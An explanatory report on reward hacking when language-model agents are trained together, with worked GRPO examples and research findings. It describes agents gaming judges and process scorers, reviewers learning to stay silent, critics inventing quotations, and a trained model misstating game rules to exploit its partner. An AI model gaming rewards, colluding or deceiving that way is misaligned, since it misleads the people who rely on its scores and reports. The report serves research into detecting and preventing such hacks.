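# Reward hacking in multi-agent reinforcement learning and the use of verifiable outcome rewards to limit it

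## What do reward hacking, multi-agent reinforcement learning and verifiable outcome rewards mean?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program through repeated attempts at a task. Each attempt gets a score, and the training procedure adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains two or more programs at once, and each program's score depends on what the others do. Reward hacking means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. One common defence is the verifiable outcome reward, which scores only the final result. A separate program computes this score by comparing the result with ground truth, such as a known correct answer.

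Multi-agent learning has a long history in games, robotics and traffic control, but its use on teams of large language models is recent. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed the training of such teams and found that nearly all the work dated from the eighteen months ending in spring 2026.

### Attempts, scores and updates

The agent is the program being trained. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action, based on what it has done and observed so far. In a language model, the policy is the trained network, and an action is a piece of text or a call to a tool such as a search engine. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task.

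A school-level maths problem might ask how many positive whole numbers divide 360 exactly. Since 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, the answer is (3+1) × (2+1) × (1+1) = 24, and the trainers have stored that answer. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the simplest form of the training loop. The model receives a question and writes several candidate solutions. A program returns 1 for each correct solution and 0 for each incorrect one. The training procedure then changes the model's parameters to make correct solutions more likely and incorrect ones less likely, and repeats the loop with another question.

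How large a change each rollout causes depends on the training method. Most of the multi-agent papers in Zhang's collection start from group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO scores each rollout against the others on the same question, and the resulting number is the rollout's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

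Suppose the model tries the 360 problem four times. It gets the answer right twice, forgets the factor 5 once and miscounts the powers of 2 once.

| Rollout | Answer | Reward | Reward − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| B | 12 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| C | 18 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| D | 24 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and every reward lies 0.5 away from it. The squared distances are all 0.25, so their average is 0.25 too, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.5. (This divides by four, the number of rollouts, as in *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026). Dividing by three, the other common convention, would give advantages of about ±0.87.)

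GRPO then applies a rollout's advantage to every token (a word or part of a word) in it. Everything the model wrote in rollouts A and D becomes more likely, including mistakes and dead ends, and everything in B and C becomes less likely. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move the model. The formula uses nothing about a rollout except its reward, so if the model had reached 24 in rollout D by a lucky guess, that rollout would have received the same +1 as a sound derivation.

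### Several agents learning at once

In *MarsRL*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) trained three language-model agents (a solver, a verifier agent and a corrector) together on mathematics problems with reference answers. The solver writes a solution, and the verifier agent reads it and reports any errors. If it reports none, the process ends. Otherwise, the corrector uses the report to rewrite the solution, and the verifier agent reads the new version. On the 360 problem, for example, the solver might leave out the factor 5 and answer 12. The verifier agent might then point out the omission, and the corrector might arrive at 24.

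A team like this does not automatically outperform its own solver. Before joint training, the open model used by Liu, Du and colleagues scored 86.5% on AIME 2025, a set of American competition math problems, when it worked alone, and 85.6% when it also acted as verifier and corrector. After joint training, the solver scored 91.1% alone and the full team scored 93.3%.

Agents that train together face a difficulty that a lone learner does not, because each agent's learning changes the others' tasks. This is called non-stationarity. For example, a verifier agent that always reports an error will usually be right while the solver still makes many mistakes. Once the solver improves, the same habit produces mostly false alarms, although the verifier agent has not changed. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists non-stationarity among the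 basic challenges of the field, along with each agent having only local information.

The standard mathematical model of a cooperative team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a model in which each agent acts on its own observations and the team receives one joint reward for the combined actions. The solution is a joint policy, meaning one policy per agent. Language-model agents may have separate networks, or they may share one set of weights and differ only in their instructions.

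A shared reward goes in full to every member of the team. An individual reward depends on what one agent did, or on how well it filled its role. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for shared rewards in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They say that individual rewards need careful hand-design for each role and that badly matched ones can set the agents against each other, whereas a shared reward leaves the agents free to specialise as the task requires.

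Sharing a reward makes credit assignment harder, though, because training has to work out which agent or step caused the result in order to reinforce the right behaviour. Suppose the solver correctly answers 24, the verifier agent wrongly reports an error, and the corrector still answers 24. Under a shared reward, the false report gets the same reward as the correct solution. Liu, Du and colleagues give this case as their reason for scoring each role separately. Zhang describes a related failure called the lazy agent, which contributes almost nothing but still receives the team's reward.

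One common layout consists of a solver, a verifier agent and a corrector, and Zhang catalogues several more. A planner may decide how to approach a task while a second agent, called the reasoner or executor, carries out the plan. Some teams add a critic. In another layout, an orchestrator splits a task into parts, gives each part to a sub-agent and combines the results. The designers need not fix the number of sub-agents in advance. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, reported that it had trained the orchestrator of its Kimi K2.5 system to create up to 100 sub-agents. In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, until a majority vote or a summarising agent determines the final answer.

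These layouts determine what a trainer can sensibly score. The obvious choice is each decision to create a sub-agent when there is an orchestrator, and each message when agents debate. Older multi-agent research rarely had to deal with either, since it mostly assumed a fixed number of agents with limited communication between them.

### What counts as reward hacking

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that software engineering and running a business, unlike Atari games, do not come with a score. People who train agents for such work have to use a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what they want. Early in training, a high proxy reward tends to go with good work. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe how strong optimisation then moves the agent into unusual behaviour that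 the proxy never measured well, so that a high score no longer reliably indicates good work.

Reward hacking is getting a high reward in a way that doesn't serve the reward's purpose. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition and cites the example of a boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

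Language models do something similar. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned a simple boat race into a text grid and tested single agents on it. GPT-5-mini, with no training on the game, repeatedly stepped onto one arrow tile to collect its reward and then back off, without completing the circuit. It averaged 9.43 points, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps, averaged 24.07. A hack need not be the best-scoring behaviour available, and under GRPO a reward counts as "high" if it is above the group's average.

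Leike and colleagues distinguish reward gaming from reward tampering. The boat's behavior is reward gaming because it exploits a flaw in what the reward measures. In reward tampering, an agent interferes with the process that computes the reward, for instance by altering the code or the stored score.

A good score on bad work is not enough to establish either. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, scripted three episodes in which a single agent had to reconcile six customer orders with delivery records. The visible score was the share of orders on the agent's list that it had marked complete. All three episodes ended with a perfect visible score and only half of the orders correct:

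- In the honest failure, the agent worked through all six orders, got two quantities wrong, left the evidence off one entry, and marked everything complete.
- In one hack, the agent reconciled three orders and marked all six complete.
- In the other hack, the agent reconciled three orders and deleted the remaining three from its list.

Kezendirane separates the hacks from the honest failure by undoing the suspect action and recomputing the score. Clearing the unsupported completion marks or restoring the deleted orders lowers each hack's score from 1.0 to 0.5. The honest failure keeps its 1.0 because there is no manipulation to undo. The test covers only behaviour, so it cannot distinguish a deliberate shortcut from confusion, but the definition of reward hacking does not require that distinction.

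Learning a task badly is different from reward hacking. The reward may be exactly right, but the agent still performs poorly because rewards came too rarely, training stalled, or the agent never tried the behaviour that would have worked. Leike and colleagues call this the reward-result gap. It usually produces a low score. On one of the grids that Çağatan and Zhao used, where the visible reward matches the real goal, GPT-5-mini misjudged its position, walked into lava and averaged about −34. An agent can also learn a task well in training and then pursue a different goal once in use. This is called goal misgeneralization, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) treats as a separate body of research from reward hacking.

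### Checkers, judges and the timing of rewards

Much depends on whether a checker or a judge computes the reward. A checker is a program that compares a result with ground truth, such as a reference answer, a suite of software tests or a proof checker. A judge is a language model, or a reward model trained on people's preferences, that estimates how good a piece of work is without ground truth. For the 360 problem, a checker looks for the number 24, while a judge reads the solution and rates it.

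Reward models and checkers are both proxies, but they fail in different ways. According to Wang and colleagues, a reward model trained on human preferences can end up favouring an authoritative tone or tidy formatting because raters tended to approve of them, and a model trained with an AI judge picks up the judge's blind spots. A checker doesn't score style, but it checks only the result, so a derivation and a guess that both end in 24 get the same mark.

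The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which took the usual method of training on human preferences and replaced the reward model with a verification function. An answer earns a fixed reward if it is verifiably correct and nothing otherwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games with a winner as suitable domains. The original GRPO experiments in *DeepSeekMath* used a trained reward model, which counts as a judge as this report uses the term. Later work such as *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) uses GRPO with a checker that gives a reward of 1 or 0.

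Many papers call the checker a "verifier", which is also the usual name for the team member that looks for errors. The checker is outside the team and has the reference answer, whereas the verifier agent is a language model in training and can be wrong. It is also a mistake to assume that any reward a program computes is verifiable. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained two agents to write summaries, one short and one detailed, with an automatic reward that combined the summaries' lengths, the overlap in their vocabulary and the number of transition words. This reward doesn't compare the summaries with any ground truth. It uses transition words such as "however" as a proxy for logical coherence, but an agent can add them without making the text more coherent. The researchers describe the metrics as simple approximations.

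An outcome reward depends only on the final result, while an intermediate reward, or process reward, comes earlier, for a reasoning step, a message, a tool call or a decision to delegate. *DeepSeekMath* tried both. In the outcome version, each solution received one score at the end, and every token in it got the same advantage. In the process version, a model trained to score individual steps, called a process reward model, rated each step of the solution, and a token's advantage was the sum of the normalised step scores from that point on.

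A verifiable outcome reward combines an outcome reward with a checker. The team of three earns 1 if it ends on 24 and 0 if it ends on 12, no matter how thorough the verifier agent's report looks. A trainer who wanted to encourage careful reading might add a small intermediate reward for every error the verifier agent reports, but the agent could then earn more by reporting errors that don't exist.

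## How can agents that learn together exploit a reward?

An agent can hack some rewards alone, as when a verifier agent invents errors to collect a bonus. Other hacks depend on what the agent's teammates do, and some of these work only because the teammates are learning too.

### Settling together on silence

Suppose two language models, a coder and a reviewer, share one reward. The coder has written a program that looks tidy but fails every test. If the reviewer doesn't report the error, the team submits the program unchanged. If it does, the coder attempts a repair, and the repaired program passes the tests 60% of the time.

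Suppose a judge scores the team by reading the conversation and the code, but cannot run the tests. It gives the tidy program 0.8. If the conversation includes a report of a serious error, the judge gives 0.5 instead, whether or not the repair works. A checker would run the tests and give 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

| Reviewer's behaviour | Reward from the judge | Average reward from a checker (true success) |
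|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 0.8 | 0 |
| Reports the error | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A combination of behaviours is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if no agent can raise its own reward by changing only its own behaviour. Silence is stable under the judge because a reviewer that starts reporting loses 0.3, and the coder has no reports to act on while the reviewer stays silent. Reporting is stable under the checker because a reviewer that stops reporting loses 0.6, as does a coder that stops making repairs.

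GRPO pushes the team in the same direction. Suppose the reviewer stays silent in five of ten rollouts and reports in the other five. Under the judge, each silent rollout gets an advantage of +1 and each reporting rollout gets −1. Under the checker, three of the five reporting rollouts succeed on average, and all five silent ones fail. The three successes get about +1.53 each and the seven failures about −0.65 each, so the average advantage is about +0.65 for reporting and −0.65 for silence.

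This can happen without the two agents agreeing on a plan. Each update makes the higher-reward behaviour more common, so under the judge the reviewer learns not to report. The checker removes the reward for silence, but the team may still not find the better arrangement. If the coder ignored every report, the reviewer would receive 0 whether or not it reported, so its updates wouldn't favour reporting.

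The 0.8 comes from a real case, and the other figures are invented. In *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, Park recorded a judge giving 0.8 to a team whose code failed every test. The judge praised the team's "peer review" in a written explanation.

Agreement can be a misleading score even without a judge. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained one model through self-play as both a proposer that wrote short Python programs and a solver that predicted their output. In some runs, the reward for a prediction was the share of the solver's 16 attempts that gave the same answer, right or wrong. Within about 200 training steps, the solver was earning almost the full reward with almost no correct answers. Its accuracy on test problems fell from about 14% before training to below 1%. The wrong consensus was also hard to leave because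 once all 16 attempts agree, they get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and GRPO has nothing to reinforce.

A single learner could also find that hack, because the solver alone produces the attempts that agree. The proposer matters because it supplies the tasks. When the researchers accepted only programs that ran and printed the same output on two runs, the same agreement reward produced about 67% accuracy.

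### Gaining at a partner's expense

The coder and the reviewer are both rewarded for a high shared score, but agents with individual rewards may have different goals. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models on social dilemmas, games in which each player does better by being selfish but all do worse if everyone is.

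The best-known social dilemma is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. In Piche and colleagues' version, two cooperators get 3 points each per round and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, it gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting therefore earns more points in any single round, whatever the partner does. The researchers called the moves A and B so that the models would be less likely to recognise the game, and trained each agent with a form of GRPO to maximise its own points. All the models they tested initially scored higher than two players who always defect would, then gradually fell towards that level.

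A second game, Trust-and-Split, lets two agents send one message each before claiming shares of ten coins. Each agent holds a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and a coin earns 10 points for the agent with the winning hand but only 1 for the other. If the two claims add up to more than ten coins, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims. The trained agents described their hands honestly and then each claimed all ten coins, so they received five each and earned 5 × 10 + 5 × 1 = 55 points as a pair. They would have earned 100 if every coin had gone to the agent with the winning hand.

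The researchers also trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, against OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, which did not learn during the experiment. After roughly 150 steps, the trained model began to win by exploiting its partner. In some conversations it misstated which hand beats which and claimed the larger share, and GPT-5 nano accepted. This shows that an agent can exploit a partner that isn't learning, though the researchers did only one run because of the cost of querying GPT-5 nano.

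The game's rules determine the points exactly, and a checker would return the same numbers, so it would be misleading to call mutual defection reward hacking. The agents defect because each earns only its own points, while the designer may care about the total. The coder and reviewer have matching incentives, but the judge's score is wrong. A checker would correct that score, but it would not stop the agents in the game from defecting. Defection also shows up in the rewards during training, since two defectors earn less than two cooperators, whereas the judge keeps giving 0.8 to a program that doesn't work.

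One way to fix the incentives is to reward each agent with the sum of both agents' points. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating then earns a player more than defecting, whether the partner cooperates (6 versus 5) or defects (5 versus 2). In Trust-and-Split, agents trained on the sum reached the maximum reward when they played each other, but agents trained on their own points exploited them and took the maximum for themselves.

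Piche and colleagues achieved more robust cooperation with Advantage Alignment, which changes the training update so that actions that benefit the partner become more likely if earlier rounds have gone well for the agent and less likely if they have gone badly. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned tit-for-tat, cooperating until the partner defected, defecting in reply, and cooperating again when the partner did. In Trust-and-Split, new agents trained specifically against six agents trained with Advantage Alignment learned to cooperate with them. The researchers had picked those six from eight training runs because they achieved the highest joint payoffs.

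When one designer trains every agent on a team, training them all on the sum of their rewards is probably enough to remove this conflict, although a shared reward can also reward lazy agents for their teammates' work. Resistance to defectors matters more when the team has to deal with agents that someone else trained.

### Opposed rewards and task-setting agents

Some designers set agents against each other on purpose. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a judge supplies the reward. The judge voted eight times on each exchange. If six votes went to the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

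If this rule were applied to the coder and the reviewer, the reviewer would no longer stay silent, because it would earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 by reporting and only 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 by staying silent. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, explain that the method aims to rule out collusion in this way, but that two models that were already misaligned could still collude to fool the judge.

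But a critic can earn as much reward for a false report as for a true one. In one version of the experiment, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws, but training gave it the same nitpicking style as a critic told to argue against every solution. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every exchange by writing at length. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it made up quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. These hacks come from opposed incentives combined with a flawed score. A checker would remove the reward for them, since an invented quotation doesn't change whether the final answer matches the reference. Despite these hacks, training with a critic under a word limit reduced hacking compared with training the solver alone on the judge's score.

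Checking one agent's work does not protect another agent's reward. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a solver to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every proof. A second agent, the conjecturer, set practice problems meant to help the solver with theorems it could not yet prove. The conjecturer received no reward for problems that the solver always failed or found too easy. Otherwise, its reward rose with difficulty, up to 7/8 for a problem solved in one attempt out of eight.

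When the conjecturer was rewarded only for difficulty, it drifted towards long, convoluted statements, and eventually more than 80% of its problems ended in an "either this or that" conclusion. These problems were hard enough to earn the reward but did not help the solver progress on the original theorems. The proof checker worked correctly throughout, but it could verify only that a proof was valid. The conjecturer's reward used the solver's resulting success rate as a proxy for the quality of an exercise. Bailey and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a language model that scored each exercise for relevance and clarity.

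A reward based on ground truth is useful only if the task has a definite answer, which is not guaranteed when another learner chooses the tasks. In some runs of *Survive or Collapse*, the solver was rewarded for correctly predicting a program's actual output. Without the filter on programs, accuracy still fell below 1%, because the proposer had filled the training pool with programs whose output depended on such things as Python's internal randomisation, so the "correct" answer carried little information. The researchers repeated the experiment in a toy language in which every valid expression has exactly one whole-number value. There, the solvers with a checked reward stayed near their starting accuracy, even without the filter.

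There is also a theoretical reason to expect task-setting agents to exploit their reward. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) considers a challenger that earns the most when the solver succeeds at a target rate. The challenger can secure that reward by finding a question that the solver gets right at exactly that rate, whatever strategy the solver uses. If the target is one in ten, for example, the challenger can ask the solver to guess a random digit. The solver can't learn anything from this question, but the challenger has no reason to ask a different one.

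### Exploits that appear when another agent changes

Because of non-stationarity, a behaviour that used to earn nothing can start to pay once another agent has learned something new.

In the classic demonstration, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained small neural networks, rather than language models, to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. Teams of one to three hiders played against teams of one to three seekers in a space with walls, boxes and ramps. Each hider earned +1 when no seeker could see any hider and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite.

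At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. After about 75 million more games, the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. After about 10 million more, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there.

The researchers expected the contest to end at that point. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers had found a flaw in the simulated world. An agent could move itself without touching the ground, and a box it was standing on and holding moved with it. Seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, used the ramp to climb onto the box and "surfed" to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking every box before building their shelter.

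The flaw had been in the simulator from the first game, but surfing became worth learning only after the hiders blocked the easier way in. Testing the environment against a fixed opponent might have missed it. The reward still measured what it was supposed to, because a surfing seeker really did see the hiders. Both this exploit and another, in which hiders fled the play area behind boxes, relied on flaws in the environment. OpenAI wrote in its post about the project that agents "quite often" exploit an environment or its physics engine in unintended ways.

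Baker and colleagues point out that when one team's gain is the other's loss, reward alone may not show whether both sides are improving or both have stalled.

Language models can also adapt to each other's tactics. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a challenger received a higher reward when a reward model gave the solver's answers low scores. Some of these contests degenerated into what the researchers called "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver began answering most requests in Python, even when code didn't help. In the debate experiments, critics often conceded early in training but rarely later. When the researchers weakened the judge and let the solver reply, the solver began using capital letters and making accusations against the critic.

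Such contests may not keep producing new exploits indefinitely. Kenton and colleagues tested solvers and critics from different points in training against each other. Win rates became fairly steady after about 40% of the training run, with no clear cycle of attack and defence. Agents playing hide-and-seek did develop a long sequence of exploits, but this took hundreds of millions of games in a world with many movable objects.

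### Typical hacks by kind of reward

The likely hack depends largely on what the trainer rewards. Zhang listed the main risks of eight kinds of team reward. In a reward that combines a judge's opinion with scores for the outcome, the steps and the tool calls, only the outcome score is based on ground truth. Some of the listed risks, such as badly matched role criteria, are design faults rather than hacks.

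| What earns the reward | Typical hack or failure |
|---|---|
| The team's shared result | An agent contributes little and still collects the reward |
| One agent's own result | The agent concentrates on subtasks that it can already solve |
| Performance in a role | The criteria for different roles don't fit together |
| Individual steps | Extra steps, or steps written to please the process reward model |
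| Tool calls | Needless calls, or invented reports of success |
| Debate messages or a judge's verdict | Padded messages, or a judge that drifts together with the agents |
| An orchestrator's decisions | Needless sub-agents that only look like parallel work |
| A weighted mixture of these | One part drowns out the others, or the balance drifts |

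## Why do rewards for intermediate steps invite hacking?

A team may exchange dozens of messages before it submits an answer, and a single reward of 1 or 0 at the end gives little information about which messages helped. Trainers therefore often add intermediate rewards for reasoning steps, messages or tool calls. Each of these rewards is another proxy, because it estimates whether a step brought the team closer to its goal. Training then maximises the sum of the intermediate and final rewards, and a policy that usually fails the task may have the highest sum.

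### How padding can outweigh success

Suppose a trainer gives 1 point for a correct final answer and 0.1 for every step that a judge finds plausible. One policy writes five plausible steps and gets the right answer 60% of the time, while another writes fifteen and gets the right answer 20% of the time.

| Policy | Average reward for success | Reward for steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps, 60% success | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
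| Fifteen steps, 20% success | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

With an outcome reward alone, the five-step policy would score higher, 0.6 to 0.2. With the step rewards, the fifteen-step policy scores higher, because its ten extra steps add 1.0 point while its lower success rate subtracts only 0.4. A policy that never solved the problem would need only twelve plausible steps to beat the five-step policy's total of 1.1.

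The same thing happens within a single GRPO update. Suppose a group of four rollouts contains a five-step success, a five-step failure and two fifteen-step failures, with rewards of 1.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5. The success and both long failures get an advantage of about +0.58, and the short failure gets −1.73. The update therefore reinforces the long failures as strongly as the success. Under an outcome reward, the success would get +1.73 and each failure −0.58.

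A smaller bonus helps up to a point. Below 0.04 per step, the five-step policy earns more than the fifteen-step one (0.75 versus 0.65 at a bonus of 0.03). But at 0.03, a policy that wrote thirty plausible steps and succeeded 10% of the time would earn 1.0. How small the bonus must be depends on how much padding the agents can get past the judge, which the trainer may not know in advance.

The example assumes that the trainer adds the step scores. Some trainers use only the last step's score, or only the lowest one, which removes the direct reward for adding steps. Agents can exploit these rules too, though in other ways.

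### What an unhackable reward would require

Skalse and colleagues built their definition of reward hacking on this kind of reversal. Take a true reward, a proxy reward and a set of policies that the agent might follow. Let J(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns. The two rewards are hackable if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′)

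In the padding example, π is the fifteen-step policy, with a true value of 0.2 and a proxy value of 1.7, and π′ is the five-step policy, with a true value of 0.6 and a proxy value of 1.1. The rewards are unhackable if no policy has a higher proxy value but a lower true value than another. In that case, a change that raises the proxy reward can never lower the true one. The definition allows ties, so a proxy may give equal value to two policies that differ in true reward.

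Skalse and colleagues illustrate when a proxy reward is hackable with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1 point. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but it never gains proxy reward by making the house worse. A proxy that gives 1 point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because the robot scores 1 for cleaning only the attic and 0 for cleaning only the other two rooms, which the owner values at 2.

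This robot has only eight policies, because it either cleans each room or doesn't. Skalse and colleagues prove that some useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, even if the proxy doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. Their main theorem covers larger sets, including the set of all policies that may choose actions at random with any probabilities. In such a set, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same value, which makes it useless for training.

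The condition is so strict because an agent can mix policies by choosing between them at random. Suppose the true reward gives a good, a middling and a bad policy 1, 0.5 and 0, while the proxy gives them 1, 0.8 and 0. Both rewards rank the three policies in the same order. An agent that follows the good policy 65% of the time and the bad one otherwise averages 0.65 under both rewards. This mix is better than the middling policy under the true reward (0.65 against 0.5) but worse under the proxy (0.65 against 0.8). A safe proxy therefore has to preserve the relative sizes of the reward differences between policies as well as their order.

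This argument works for agents that can pick a policy at random at the start and stick with it. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for agents that choose each action from the current state alone. The problem remains even if we consider only policies that come close to the maximum reward, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but not that training will find it. An agent can't be rewarded for a fifteen-step answer it never tries, and a trainer may stop before padding dominates. Skalse and colleagues call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking" and leave open when limited training on a hackable proxy is safe. Their definition also counts reversals that hardly matter in practice, such as when a dishwashing robot could have solved climate change but would have earned no proxy reward for it.

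The theorem applies to any proxy, not just step rewards. For example, if the designers want readable code that works, a checker that only runs tests is also a hackable proxy. The argument against step rewards in particular is that they add more things to exploit, usually without adding more ground truth. Zhang noticed that reported gains over each method's own baseline tended to be smaller for methods with many intermediate rewards than for methods with few. The studies differ too much for a direct comparison, and Zhang offers the pattern only as a hypothesis.

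### Training on learned step scores

Trainers seldom have a reference answer for each reasoning step, so they often rely on a process reward model's estimate. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested how robust three open process reward models are when scoring mathematical solutions between 0 and 1. Two were Skywork models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the third was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. All the experiments involved single agents.

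The researchers first edited existing solutions and compared the scores before and after. Rewording a solution hardly changed its score, as should be the case with a good scorer. But inserting an invented assumption into the reasoning lowered the score by only 0.15 on average with the larger Skywork model, compared with 0.78 with the Qwen model. Deleting the question lowered the score by only 0.20 with Skywork and 0.07 with Qwen. Without the question, a scorer can check some of the arithmetic but not whether the solution answers the question.

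In a second test, an optimisation procedure searched for strings of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. A string of 100 tokens raised the small Skywork model's average score from 0.24 to 0.95 on the eight solutions used in the search, and from 0.31 to 0.92 on eight new ones. The attack largely failed on the other two models. On the new solutions, the larger Skywork model's average rose from 0.32 to 0.38, and the Qwen model's fell from 0.29 to 0.25. The attack used the scorer's internal gradients, which an agent in ordinary reinforcement learning does not have.

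In the third test, an ordinary training run, Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a small language model on competition problems from AIME 2024, with a process reward model's score as the only reward.

| Scorer | Rule for combining step scores | Reward during training | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | Score of the last step | Rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Never above about 4% |
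| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Lowest score of any step | Reached 1.0 within 100 updates | Fell to 0% |

With the Qwen scorer, the model eventually answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no mathematics and therefore no mistake. Under the lowest-score rule, adding steps could never raise the reward, so the model did best by writing almost nothing, the opposite of padding. This worked even though the scorer had resisted the optimised strings.

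When trained with the Skywork scorer, the model wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To measure how much of the higher reward came from style, the researchers had the trained model's solutions to AIME 2025 problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The average score rose from 0.246 to 0.641 with training and fell to 0.472 after rewording, which removed 43% of the gain. The remaining gain did not reflect an ability to solve the problems either, since accuracy in training stayed near zero.

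These runs show that training can raise step scores almost to the maximum without producing correct answers. The experiment had no run with an outcome reward, so it doesn't show that one would have worked better. A model this weak would rarely have earned an outcome reward on problems this hard.

Comparing a model's work with a human example doesn't necessarily prevent reward hacking. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to critique two responses to a request and choose the better one. It earned an outcome reward for choosing the response that people preferred. It could also earn a process reward if a second language model judged that its critique made the same main points as a human critique.

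The researchers first measured this match by recall, the share of the human's points that the critique covered. The model learned to make too many points, and its training reward rose while its benchmark performance fell. The researchers then switched to the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's points that match the human's. Late in longer training runs, the model began repeating the same critiques. Its responses became very long, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

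Wang and colleagues responded by instructing the comparing model to check first for repeated arguments. They give no figures for these hacks, so it's unclear how much performance the model lost.

### Scored turns, messages and tool calls in teams

A team of agents produces more answers to score than a single agent does. For example, three agents debating over three turns produce nine answers. In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) had agents debate each question and scored each agent's answer at every turn. The majority answer on the last turn became the team's answer. The main experiments trained two agents over three turns on school mathematics problems and on questions about whether one text follows from another.

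The scores came from a language model trained on solutions labelled correct or incorrect. The researchers call it a verifier, but it was a judge because it had no reference answer to compare the solutions with. It classified 91% of the mathematics solutions and 92% of the text answers correctly.

One version of the reward gives each answer the average score of that agent's answers from the current turn to the last. If an agent's three answers score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, their rewards are 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9. Another version averages the later scores across the whole team, so an agent also gains when its answer helps its teammates. Both versions reward useful early contributions, but they also spread the effect of a hack to the rewards for earlier answers. In the first version, a trick that adds 0.3 to the last answer's score also adds 0.15 to the reward for the second answer and 0.1 to the reward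 for the first.

Park and colleagues found several exploits during training and patched them one at a time:

| What the agents did | Patch |
|---|---|
| Gave very short answers with too little reasoning | A penalty for answers under 50 tokens, which the agents sometimes got around by using alternative end markers |
| Wrote meaningless text on the text questions, despite the minimum length | A prompt that checked whether the answer contained proper reasoning |
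| Repeated sequences of two to five tokens | A penalty of 10 points for more than three repeats in a row, except for numbers |
| Added words or punctuation after the final boxed answer | A penalty for anything after the box |

Park and colleagues report that the patches greatly reduced the hacking, though they give no rates. The first two rows show why patching can take a long time. A minimum length rules out the shortest answers, but an agent can meet it with meaningless text, so the trainer needs another test for reasoning, which is also a proxy.

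A single agent could have found all of these exploits, so the list doesn't show that teams hack more. In a team, however, an inflated score could mislead a teammate as well as distort training. From the second turn on, agents saw the scores of their own and their teammates' earlier answers, along with a note that the scores were generally reliable.

Agents can pad their messages to each other much as they pad reasoning steps. Zhang reports that when a judge or process reward model scores messages, agents make them longer to collect partial credit, and that researchers have observed this in debate-style training. For example, the critics in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs won by writing at length. In a team, padding can also make more work for the other agents, who have to read it.

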